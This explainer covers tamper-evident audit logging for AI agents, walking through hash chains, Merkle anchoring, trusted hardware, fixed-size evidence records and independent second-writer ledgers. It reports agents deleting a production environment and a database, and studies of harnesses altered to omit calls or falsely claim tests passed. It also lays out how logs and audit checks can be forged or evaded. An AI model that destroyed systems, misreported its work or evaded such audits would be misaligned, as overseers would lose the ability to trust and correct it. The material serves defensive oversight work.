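# Constant-size cryptographic evidence for AI event logs: hash chains, Merkle anchoring and trusted hardware

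## What a tamper-evident log of AI events is and what it defends against

A tamper-evident log is a series of records in which changing, removing or rearranging an entry afterwards leaves a mismatch that a later checker can find. Computer scientists developed the methods from the 1990s onwards for time-stamps, audit files and web certificates. Companies that run AI systems now have a use for these methods because many of the systems work as agents, in which a language model issues commands to other software, sometimes thousands over hours or days, and changes files and databases. When something breaks, somebody has to establish what ran and who allowed it.

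In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) was interrupted for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Both accounts could be true, since the agent may have issued the command using permissions that a person should never have given it. Apportioning the blame would require evidence of the command, the permissions in force and any approval, which a company normally records in logs on its own machines. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's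 *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Even if AWS had released the report and the logs, it could have edited them first, and a customer claiming damages could not have told from the logs whether it had.

Asking the agent what it did does not settle the matter either. In another incident, an agent deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds and then wrote that it had run "a destructive action without being asked". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. The agent's account may well be accurate, but the agent composed it after the deletion.

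Suppose a hospital group, the operator, runs a decision-support service for its doctors. For each request, the service fetches patient data, calls a language model, calls a tool that checks for drug interactions, and waits for a doctor to approve the dose. Each of these steps is an event, and the service produces 1,000 events a second, or 86.4 million a day. The full content of an event, such as the prompt, the output or a tool's arguments, is its payload, which may be a few bytes or many megabytes. Software called the recorder turns each event into a small evidence record and stores the payload separately. Months later, an auditor who saw none of this happen has to decide how far to believe the records.

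### The building blocks

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which takes a string of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always returns 32 bytes. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter gives an unrelated result. The most important property is collision resistance, which *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) defines as follows: it is computationally infeasible to find two different strings x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′). Such pairs must exist, since there are infinitely many strings and only 2^256 possible SHA-256 hashes, but the claim is that nobody can find one. A generic search for a SHA-256 collision takes around 2^128 attempts, or some ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. So an auditor who has kept a scan's 32-byte hash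 since March can hash a 50-megabyte file received in October and know whether it is the same scan.

A digital signature is a short tag that the recorder computes from a record and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the recorder signs "5 mg" and somebody changes the record to "50 mg", the check fails. Cryptographers require signatures to have existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, which means that a forger who can obtain valid signatures on any messages he chooses still cannot produce one for a message he never submitted. This doesn't restrain whoever holds the private key, so a hospital that signs its own records can change "5 mg" to "50 mg" and sign again.

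A hash chain links each record to the one before. Start with a string of zeros, ℓ₀, and for the record rⱼ compute

ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ rⱼ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Say that r₁ records the model's recommendation, r₂ the interaction check and r₃ the doctor's approval. A change to r₂ changes ℓ₂ and therefore ℓ₃, the chain tip, which commits to all three records. Haber and Stornetta compare the older practice of the laboratory notebook, with its numbered, sewn-in pages and no page left blank. The comparison also shows where a chain is weak. Nobody can slip a page into the notebook, but its owner could copy out a whole new one, and with software the copying takes moments. The chain helps only an auditor who has ℓ₃ from somewhere other than the operator's disk.

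Checking a single record in a chain is also inefficient, because the operator has to produce everything that came after it to show that it lies under today's tip. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs. With four records, the operator hashes each one to get a, b, c and d, then hashes a with b to get g, c with d to get h, and g with h to get the root. To prove that the third record belongs to the batch, the operator hands over the record, d and g. The auditor computes c from the record, h from c and d, and the root from g and h, then compares the result with the original root. The hashes d and g are the inclusion proof, and each doubling of the batch adds only one more hash. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* compares the two methods for a log of 80 million events, close to one day at the hospital. A hash chain might need an 800 MB trace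 to prove that a randomly chosen event is present, while their tree needs 3 KB.

An operator can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain, so these logs need an anchor, which is a chain tip or tree root held by someone whose copy the operator cannot rewrite. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that to establish that a document existed before a given moment, one has to cause an event, based on the document, that others can observe. The hospital might send its chain tip to a time-stamping company every hour. The company receives 32 bytes and learns nothing about any patient. If the hospital rewrites Tuesday's records on Friday, the recomputed tip no longer matches the one the company has held since Tuesday. Records written since the last anchor have no such protection, and the time between an event and the next anchor is called the event's exposure window. With hourly anchors, the hospital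 could have up to 3.6 million unprotected records at a time.

Trusted hardware can provide evidence of which code the recorder is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the machine's owner, and attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code is running inside it. When the hospital loads its recorder into a TEE, the processor hashes the code and signs the result. The auditor compares that hash with the hash of the published version, and the two differ if someone has patched the recorder to skip certain tool calls. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a logging design for AI agents, proposes this as future work for the gateway through which an agent calls its tools. The auditor would then rely on the signed hash instead of the operator's word that logging was switched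 on. The paper lists a stolen attestation key and a side channel outside the isolated code as remaining risks.

### The attacks, and who might try them

Eight attacks cover what a dishonest or captured party can do to such a log.

| Attack | Example at the hospital | Who is placed to try it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Someone changes a recorded dose from 50 mg to 5 mg | Outside intruder, insider, operator |
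| Insert | Someone adds an approval for last Tuesday | Insider, operator |
| Delete | Someone removes the record of one tool call | Outside intruder, insider, operator |
| Reorder | Someone moves an approval ahead of the action that in fact preceded it | Insider, operator |
| Cut off the end | Someone discards everything after 14:05 and blames a crash | Outside intruder, insider, operator |
| Fork | The hospital shows one history to the regulator and another to a patient's lawyer | Operator |
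| Leave out at the time of writing | The agent reaches a database by a route that bypasses the recorder | The agent's own software, operator, an intruder in control |
| Make up at the time of writing | The service reports an approval that no doctor gave, and the recorder seals it | The agent's own software, operator, an intruder in control |

Outsiders have the most obvious motive to tamper with a log. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021) observe in *SealFS*, which describes a tamper-evident file system, that intruders usually forge log files to hide or fake evidence. Crosby and Wallach worry more about insiders with high-level access who can subvert the logging system. The operator is the hardest to defend against, since it may own the machines, the keys and the recorder. The agent's software can also make the log wrong by accident. An agent with a command line and write access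 to the log directory can damage the log by mistake, and a badly written integration can report a failed tool call as successful.

An attacker can edit, insert, delete, reorder, truncate or fork a history that the recorder has already written. Cryptography is a strong defense against these attacks, provided that the auditor holds something the attacker could not rewrite. Test results can understate the importance of this condition. Bindschaedler and colleagues staged edits, deletions, reorderings and forks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. With a hash chain alone, their verifier caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions and missed the final entry, which has no successor to expose a change. It caught no forks until the log had outside anchors, and then it caught them all. But the simulated attacker who edited an entry did not recompute the later links. A competent operator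 would, and without an anchor the edits would then go undetected at all ten positions.

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that nobody can feasibly find two different sequences of records that lead to the same chain tip, and calls this property "non-equivocation". An operator can still fork a log, because the fork gives each reader a different tip. The readers can detect the fork by comparing tips or consulting the same anchor.

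Tamper evidence does not reveal events that were omitted or fabricated when the log was written. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has taken over the logging machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. The same is true if the operator was dishonest from the start, so an unaltered log can still be false. Integrity means that entries have not changed since they were recorded, while completeness means that every event that belonged in the log reached it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal of their design, though a buyer might expect it from the phrase "tamper-evident audit trail".

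A tamper-evident log protects integrity only by making tampering detectable. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography cannot stop anyone from deleting a log; preventing deletion requires write-once media or paper. Detection also depends on auditing. Crosby and Wallach make auditing part of the definition: if a logger knows that nobody will audit an entry, tampering with it will go undetected, so the log is not tamper-evident.

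### From time-stamps to records of one size

The designs differ in how far they trust the record-keeper. Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to date documents without relying on the honesty of the dating service, so they had the service put data from earlier certificates into each new one. They conceded that the service could still cheat by building a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), the journal version of Schneier and Kelsey's work, assumes that the machine can be trusted until an attacker takes it over, and aims to stop the attacker from reading earlier entries or altering them undetectably. Crosby and Wallach (2009) did not trust the logger at any point, and let auditors demand proof that the current log extends earlier versions. *Certificate Transparency* (2013), by Laurie, Langley and Kasper, uses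 essentially the same tree as Crosby and Wallach for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. A later specification has since replaced it. In a paper dated February 2026, Leo Kao of the company Codebat Technologies proposed a version for AI systems in regulated fields such as clinical trials and finance. It uses standard cryptography but adds a new requirement that every evidence record be exactly the same size, whatever the event.

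One reason to keep records the same size is that a record's length can reveal information about its contents. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, each log entry contains the encrypted data itself, so a person with a copy of the file and no keys can still see which entries are long. Kao gives a medical example, in which a large record may reveal an imaging study or a long clinical note. If the recorder instead hashes each part of the event and keeps only a fixed number of hashes, a scan and a one-word answer produce records of the same length. The argument is sound but limited. Kao does not measure how much an observer could learn from lengths in practice. The payloads also still exist, and anyone who can see the payload store can see their sizes unless the operator pads them. A fixed record size also does not hide how many events a patient's visit produced, or when they occurred.

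The other reason to keep records the same size is that it makes storage and checking easier to plan. At 86.4 million events a day, every 100 bytes in the hospital's record format adds 8.64 GB of storage a day, whatever the events contain. Each record takes the same number of hash computations and one signature check, and equal-sized records suit processors that handle many items in parallel. Kao describes the work of checking as independent of the size of the event, which is true of the number of hash computations but not of the time they take. An auditor who checks only signatures and chain links does the same work for every record, but confirming that a 50-megabyte scan matches its hash also requires reading all 50 megabytes.

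## Choosing where events are captured

A log can hold only the events that reach the recorder, so developers must first decide where to put it. An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that sends prompts to the model, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. Most developers record events in the harness because every step passes through it. Another option is a gateway, a separate program between the harness and the model or its tools that records what passes through. An operator can also use both and compare the two logs, which takes more work, but the evidence so far supports doing so.

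### Recording inside the harness

A recorder inside the harness has access to the most information. At the hospital, the harness assembles the prompt from the patient's file, checks permissions, retries a failed call and shows the recommendation to the doctor, and the recorder can log all of it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists events worth logging, including permission checks, access to credentials and changes to the agent's memory. Some of these may never leave the harness. But the paper finds that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite.

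Adding a hash chain to such a file is easy. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a small Python package that keeps such a chain from inside an agent, so that a customer can check the file without the vendor's permission. The vendor could still recompute the chain, so Zorz recommends anchoring it with an outside witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. This exposes deletions made after those values are stored, but not events that the harness never recorded, because the count never included them.

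*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how far an outsider can rely on records that harnesses write about themselves. The researchers first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for programming, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None keeps such a record, though three keep an append-only log that the framework itself writes, in one case with a checksum it also computes. The other thirteen keep nothing of the kind. A language model judged the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. Human reviewers sided with the first model, which had given no credit there, but did not recheck the other fifteen verdicts. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

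They then tested whether a hash chain would have helped. They added one to the record of aider, a coding agent, and modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a claim the model never made, that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it had to, because a chain hashes whatever it receives. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves more generally that the integrity of a party's own entries cannot establish that they are complete.

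Records can also lose events when nobody is trying to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran another coding agent, SWE-agent, unmodified, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made. In all, 37 of 412 calls were missing. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This accounts for 21 of the missing calls. Another 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

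SWE-agent discarded the calls it refused, so these gaps mostly don't hide actions, but they do hide what the model tried to do, which an investigator might want to know. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A buyer can't tell from the records whether their harness has this problem, because the faulty records look complete and orderly.

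### What the record alone can reveal

To test whether a careful reader could notice that something is wrong, Dai and colleagues had the five harnesses carry out fourteen programming tasks. They gave the records to three models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro, along with the output of the failing test and the final changes to the code. The models correctly named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. So the records are useful for finding out what went wrong, as long as they are accurate.

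The readers did much worse at judging whether the records were honest. The researchers changed 115 records in one place each, by removing, rewriting or adding a message. Claude did best, flagging 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. DeepSeek also flagged 49% of the altered copies, but 20% of the originals. Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies and 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%. Omissions were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. Stronger models will probably catch more clumsy edits, but a neat omission leaves no evidence in the text.

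The models also overestimated how well their evidence was supported. For each answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on and label whether anything besides the agent's own words supported them. The share of quotations they labeled as having such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share found by a mechanical check of who wrote each passage. When an operator asks a model to review its logs, the model's confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that the logs are sound.

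A stricter format can make some omissions visible without any judgment by the reader. Yamakawa (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, proposes that every attempt must have exactly one matching outcome. This is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards, and it expired in September 2026. For each kind of operation, the log has to satisfy

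attempts = successes + denials + errors.

Suppose the hospital's log for one hour contains 1,000 attempts to call the drug-interaction checker, with 970 successes, 20 denials and 10 errors. If one success record goes missing, the auditor finds 1,000 attempts but only 999 outcomes. Each outcome must also identify its attempt, so a duplicate of another outcome cannot replace the missing one. The auditor allows a grace period for calls still in progress, which is 60 seconds by default and at most 300 seconds.

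The draft describes this rule as "guaranteeing no selective logging", which is too strong. If the harness omits both one of 1,000 attempts and its outcome, the log contains 999 of each and passes. SWE-agent's lost calls are a real example, since both the call and the refusal are missing. The draft also lets the software insert an artificial timeout when the grace period ends. If the interaction checker answered but the recorder lost the answer, the artificial timeout balances the count but records the wrong outcome. An auditor would do better to treat these timeouts as "outcome unknown" and ask why there are so many.

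The rule is still worth keeping because it adds only one record per action and catches crashes and half-finished writes. It works best when the recorder writes the attempt before the action starts and an anchor covers that record before the result arrives. The operator then cannot see an embarrassing result and drop both records without detection.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes that systems record the decision to permit or refuse an action, not only the action. The log then includes refusals and unused permissions. According to the draft, this approach does not help with "systems that never ask".

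### Recording at a gateway

Moving the recorder to a gateway prevents a bug in the harness from corrupting the log directly. If the hospital's service calls the interaction checker through a gateway, the gateway can record the tool's name, the arguments and the answer, whatever the harness writes in its own file. However, it can record only the traffic that passes through it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compare several positions in *guardscope*, a framework for measuring which of an agent's actions a control checks. A check inside the harness covers the actions that the harness dispatches. A gateway has the full content of the requests it handles, but an agent can have ways to act that bypass it. A monitor in the operating system's kernel observes nearly everything the agent's processes do, but it doesn't capture the content and also picks up unrelated processes.

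The completeness of a gateway log therefore depends on how well the operator controls the other routes. The hospital needs network rules and permissions that let the service reach patient data and the model only through the gateway, and it needs to test that they work. Attesting the gateway's code would not show that all traffic goes through it.

The gateway's other advantage is that it can block an action until it has saved a record. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call. The service saves its decision to a hash chain in a database before it answers, and returns an error if the save fails. Shaw used 13 kinds of fault to crash, freeze, slow and disconnect the service and the components it depends on. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the chain.

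For comparison, Shaw changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each write before the data was safely on disk. Crashes then lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs. Every chain still verified because the lost entries were the newest, and a chain with its end missing looks like a shorter chain. Several existing products also save their logs after the event. Shaw cites a commercial gateway whose first audit queue silently lost data in production, and Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine that discards its oldest unsent log entries when its buffer fills.

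Saving first produces a different error, in which the chain lists a tool call as allowed but the tool never ran. In the fault tests, 287 requests received no answer although the service had recorded a decision, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. In both cases, the client might have given up without running the tool. Because the chain records only decisions, an auditor who wants to establish that the hospital's service ran the interaction check also needs a record from the checker or from the service that called it.

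The operator has to choose what happens when the gateway can't save anything. The service can fail closed, which stops the call, or fail open, which lets it run. In Shaw's system, when a call fails open, the client writes a gap marker noting that the call went ahead without a recorded decision. Failing closed keeps the log complete, but a hospital may not want a full disk to block a check for dangerous drug combinations. It could reasonably fail open for reading and checking, and fail closed for anything that changes a prescription. Shaw's product fails open by default, so a buyer who wants a complete log has to set it to fail closed.

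The tests covered accidents but not sabotage, and Shaw built both the service and the program that checked it. Recording an action before executing it is still easy to justify, and standards drafts are moving toward it. According to Shaw, the latest revision of *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires a record before execution for denied and high-risk actions, and adds signed statements that the log is complete. Such a statement could make an operator answerable for a false claim, but it does not independently prove that the log is complete.

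### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a party or process outside the audited system that keeps its own record of the same events. The idea is entering standards work. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), also an IETF draft, would have each participant in an interaction generate its own audit records, with optional independent third-party logging. Dai and colleagues built a second writer for coding agents and measured what it catches.

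To be useful, a harness must call the model and act on its environment, so the design captures events at both boundaries. A logging proxy at the model boundary records every request and reply, and another process at the environment boundary records every program started and every file changed. Their entries form a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service time-stamps the ledger.

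To compare the accounts, software splits the harness's record into units, such as a piece of model text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output, and searches in both directions between the record and the ledger. A unit found only in the ledger is an omission, while one found only in the record is a fabrication or a rewrite. The researchers call the search for fabrications and rewrites the reverse check. Each record format needs a splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines and some exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

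The comparison caught all 28 false aider records whose hash chains had verified. The researchers then applied it to altered records one at a time, without using the originals, as an auditor would have to.

| Records tested | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records, five formats | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 1 of 115 |
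| New runs with GPT-5.5, three formats, rules fixed beforehand | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 0 of 84 |
| Two further formats, same fixed rules | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 0 of 56 |

On the held-out records, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but the low false-alarm figure makes the reverse check look better than it is. The researchers added some exemptions after reading some of these records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The second row is better evidence because they fixed every rule before the runs took place. There, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms from the reverse check. The search for omissions reported 15 of the 84 unaltered records in that row, correctly, because they were SWE-agent records with missing calls. The rules were still strict enough to catch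 mismatches, since the reverse check flagged all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledgers of different tasks.

The checks also withstood a model that was trying to defeat them, after the researchers repaired one weakness that it exposed.

Recording at both the model and environment boundaries was necessary. In one experiment, the researchers made a harness change a failed test into a pass before the result reached the model or the model-side ledger, so the ledger recorded a false pass. The environment side had recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. This revealed the false pass in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

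The ledger needs at least 1.08 times the storage of the records it checks, enough for a copy of the records plus about 8% for its own entries. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much space as the records, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the copying program kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call.

An operator that keeps only fixed-size hashes could compare those instead of the text, but both writers would have to encode each event identically, because one extra line ending would make the hashes differ even if neither record had been altered. Even the text comparison missed four rewritten SWE-agent outputs in an early test because the ledger kept line endings that SWE-agent had removed.

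### What a second writer misses

A harness could change the text of a run's last tool output undetected. The proxy normally records each output when the harness sends it back to the model, but no model call follows the last one, and the environment side has only the exit code. At the hospital, this output might be the confirmation that the service saved a prescription. The remedy is for the prescription system to keep its own record of what it received. The doctor's approval needs a separate record too, because it may cross neither boundary if the doctor gives it on a screen that the harness controls.

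The ledger is also useless if the harness can write to it or bypass it. In the runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues gave the two writers separate database accounts and confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the proxy. No outside connection succeeded. However, the runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, and a hospital service with dozens of connected systems would be harder to confine.

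An operator that controls both the harness and the ledger can falsify both from the start, or rewrite both to match before an anchor covers them. A second writer under the operator's control therefore protects well against a faulty harness but only weakly against the operator.

The model provider can supply copies of model calls that the operator doesn't control. OpenAI had stored all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and its copies matched the ledger byte for byte. The comparison also gave the same findings when the researchers replaced their own copies with the provider's. For two other harnesses, which receive the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. An operator relying on these copies should therefore check in advance which calls the provider stores and for how long. A hospital might also forbid the provider from keeping patient data, and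 a hospital that runs a model on its own servers has no outside provider to supply copies. Even a full set of copies covers only the exchanges with the model, so evidence of what the tools did must come from another source.

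## Designing the fixed-size evidence record

Kao hashes each field of an event separately and signs the hashes together. A single hash of the whole event would be simpler and would also expose any change, but separate hashes let an auditor check, for example, which software version ran without reading a patient's file. Kao proves that such records are hard to forge or reuse. However, the proofs depend on how the designer encodes events as bytes, and they don't cover privacy, so encoding and privacy require most of the design work.

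### Generating and verifying a record

The designer fixes the number of fields, k, and chooses an encoding function φᵢ for each one. The function takes the event E and returns the bytes that belong in that field, so one function might return the prompt and another the model's reply. To generate a record, the recorder takes four steps:

1. It applies each φᵢ to the event.
2. It hashes each result, which gives the field fᵢ = H(φᵢ(E)).
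3. It puts the k hashes in a fixed order to form the record, ev = (f₀, f₁, …, fₖ₋₁).
4. It signs ev with its private key and stores the signature beside it.

To verify the record, the auditor needs the event, the record, the signature and the recorder's public key. The auditor applies the same functions to the event, hashes the results, and rejects the record if any hash differs from the stored one. If all k hashes match, the auditor checks the signature. Because one signature covers every field, nobody can move the output hash from one record to another without signing again.

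*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025), a companion paper, gives an eight-field layout, which Codebat uses in its own product. The table applies this layout to one model call at the hospital.

| Field | Kao's definition | What the hospital hashes for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Workflow or job identifier | Request 4471, step 2, "model call", 3 March 2026, 14:05:09 |
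| Model | Model binary or parameters | The model's name and version |
| Code | Container image or code snapshot | The harness's container image |
| Input | Input data or configuration | The exact prompt and the model's settings |
| Output | Output artifacts | The exact reply, which recommends 5 mg |
| Policy | Policy state or ethics-board identifier | Version 12 of the dosing rules |
| Environment | TEE measurement or attestation | The measurement of the recorder's TEE |
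| Link | Previous evidence or audit chain | The previous chain tip |

Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, and a signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, takes 64. The eight-field record is therefore 8 × 32 + 64 = 320 bytes long, and a twelve-field record would be 448 bytes. Kao reports, based on Codebat's own deployments, that 8 to 12 fields are often enough for clinical and pharmaceutical workflows. At the hospital, eight-field records would take up 27.6 GB a day and twelve-field records 38.7 GB. The size is constant only for a given configuration. If the hospital switched to signatures that resist quantum computers, each record would grow to several kilobytes.

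The layout has no field for the time, the kind of event or the person involved, so the hospital has to put these in the context field. The model field is meant for a hash of the model's parameters, but a hospital that rents a model from a vendor never sees them. It can hash only the name and version that the vendor reports, and this hash stays the same if the vendor changes the model without reporting it. A hospital that runs its own model can hash the parameters, but it should do so once and reuse the result, because it can't hash a 100-gigabyte file 1,000 times a second.

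### What the proofs cover

Cryptographers often define a security property as a game and then put a limit on the attacker's chance of winning, which they call the attacker's advantage. In Kao's binding game, the attacker knows the public key and may ask the recorder for records of any events he likes. He wins if he produces two different events and one signed record that verifies for both. If this were feasible, the hospital could show one auditor a record as evidence of a 5 mg recommendation, and another auditor the same record as evidence of 50 mg. Kao proves that

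Adv(binding) ≤ k · Adv(collision),

where Adv(collision) is the chance of finding a collision in the hash function with about the same effort.

If one record verifies for both E and E′, then H(φᵢ(E)) = H(φᵢ(E′)) for every i, because the verifier recomputed every field. If the two events have different encodings in at least one field, that field gives two different inputs with the same hash, which is a collision. Anyone who can win the game can therefore find collisions. The factor k appears because Kao's collision finder picks one of the k fields at random, and that field may not contain the collision. The proof in Kao's companion paper checks all k fields instead, which removes the factor. The difference hardly matters in practice, since a factor of eight lowers a 128-bit security level by only 3 bits.

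This argument doesn't depend on the signature, so it also applies to an operator that holds the private key. Once an outside party has a copy of the record, the hospital can't find a second event that matches the record.

In the tamper-detection game, the attacker may again request records of any events. He wins if he produces a signed record that verifies for an event he never submitted. The bound has a second term for forged signatures:

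Adv(tampering) ≤ k · Adv(collision) + Adv(forgery).

If the attacker's winning record matches one that the recorder signed for another event, then one record fits two events, which gives a collision by the binding argument. Otherwise, the attacker has a valid signature on a record the recorder never signed, which is a forgery. The attacker's chance of winning is therefore at most the chance of finding a collision plus the chance of forging a signature.

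This guarantee does not hold against anyone who has the private key, and it does not cover made-up events. An attacker who persuades the recorder to sign an approval that no doctor gave has not won the security game, because he submitted that event himself. Kao writes that tamper detection guarantees "valid evidence can only originate from honest executions", but the theorem shows only that the recorder ran its algorithm on the event it received. Both theorems concern single records, and a third covers the chain that links them.

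The companion paper makes the game stricter by also counting a second valid signature on an existing record as a win. Its proof treats this as a forgery, but the usual definition of unforgeability covers only messages that nobody has signed before. With ECDSA, which the paper mentions, anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one. The second signature doesn't change the recorded dose, but it means software shouldn't use the signature as a record's unique identifier.

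### Capturing every difference between events

Both proofs assume that the encodings are "collectively injective", which means that for any two different events, at least one encoding φᵢ returns different bytes. If this is false, two different events can have the same record, and an attacker can exploit this without finding a hash collision.

The easiest way to break the assumption is to join strings without marking where each one ends. Joining "ab" and "c" gives "abc", as does joining "a" and "bc", so both pairs have the same SHA-256 hash, which begins ba7816bf. Suppose the hospital's recorder joins the name of a vitamin to its dose. A prescription for 25 mg of B1 and one for 5 mg of B12 both become "B125 mg", so the signature, chain and anchor would be equally valid for either.

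*SHA-3 Derived Functions*, a standard from the US agency NIST, defines a function called TupleHash that prevents this by encoding each string's length in front of it, so ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd") have different hashes. A recorder that uses SHA-256 can do the same by hashing "2:B1,5:25 mg" for the first prescription and "3:B12,4:5 mg" for the second. Fixed-length strings don't need a length prefix. For example, Kao suggests hashing a TEE's measurement joined to its configuration, which is safe as long as every measurement has the same length.

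NIST also lets users add a label, so that hashes computed for different purposes don't match. Without labels in an evidence record, a tool that returns its input unchanged produces identical hashes in the input and output fields, and an observer can see that nothing changed. A label can also include the version of the encoding rules, so that an auditor knows which version to apply.

The encodings can also miss a difference because the designer left out an attribute. For example, many models have a "temperature" setting that controls how random their replies are. If no field covers it, the hospital can later claim any temperature, and the record will still verify. The recorder can guard against this by putting every attribute that has no field of its own into the context field.

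### Choosing a canonical encoding

An auditor can verify a record only by hashing exactly the same bytes as the recorder did. Common data formats don't guarantee this. In JSON, the text format that most web services use, a program can write the number one as 1, 1.0 or 0.1e1, and it can list an object's entries in any order. Each version has a different hash. A canonical encoding avoids this problem by allowing only one version.

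The hospital can avoid much of the problem by storing each payload exactly as the recorder hashed it. Lundblade (2026) points out in the IETF draft *CBOR Serialization and Determinism* that most applications that hash or sign data don't need a canonical encoding, because the recipient gets the exact bytes the sender signed. Applications do need one when two parties have to construct the bytes independently. The hospital would need one if it kept events in database columns and reassembled them for an audit, or if a second writer hashed the same events. It makes sense to store the exact bytes and also use a canonical encoding, since stored text can change slightly when someone moves it to a new database.

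*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form of JSON. It removes the spaces between items, sorts entries by name, forbids duplicate names and writes each number in one way. JCS handles large numbers poorly because it treats every number as a double-precision floating-point value, which can represent every whole number only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. A timestamp that counts nanoseconds since 1970 is now around 1.8 × 10¹⁸, and double-precision values of that size are 256 apart. If the auditor's program rounds the timestamp and the recorder's program didn't, an unaltered record fails verification. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as strings, which works if every program does so.

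CBOR is a binary format that holds similar data. Ordinary CBOR doesn't solve the problem, because the same data can have more than one encoding. Lundblade shows that the list [1, 2] can be encoded as the bytes 82 01 02 or 9f 01 02 ff. Deterministic CBOR removes this choice by requiring an encoder to use the shortest form of each number, state the length of each list or string at the start, and sort entries by their encoded names.

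| | JSON with JCS | Deterministic CBOR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5.0 | Same text: 5 | Different bytes: 05 and f9 45 00 |
| Nanosecond timestamps | Exact only as strings | Exact |
| Raw bytes, such as an image | Need conversion to text | Go in directly |
| "é" as one character, or as "e" plus an accent | Different bytes | Different bytes |
| Readable in a text editor | Yes | No |

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose deterministic CBOR for the Agent Flight Recorder. They say it eliminates JSON's problems with numbers, ordering and Unicode, the standard for representing text, but it does not fully solve the Unicode problem. In an earlier version of the IETF draft, Lundblade (2025) warns that programs can represent some characters in several ways and that designers have to deal with this themselves. A stricter variant called dCBOR deals with it by requiring a standard form for accented characters,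 and it also encodes 2 and 2.0 identically, according to McNally (2025), one of its designers.

The log should preserve the exact text of prompts and replies rather than standardize it, because the two forms of "é" can reach a language model as different inputs and might produce different replies. The recorder can do this by encoding prompts and replies as raw bytes, which these rules do not change.

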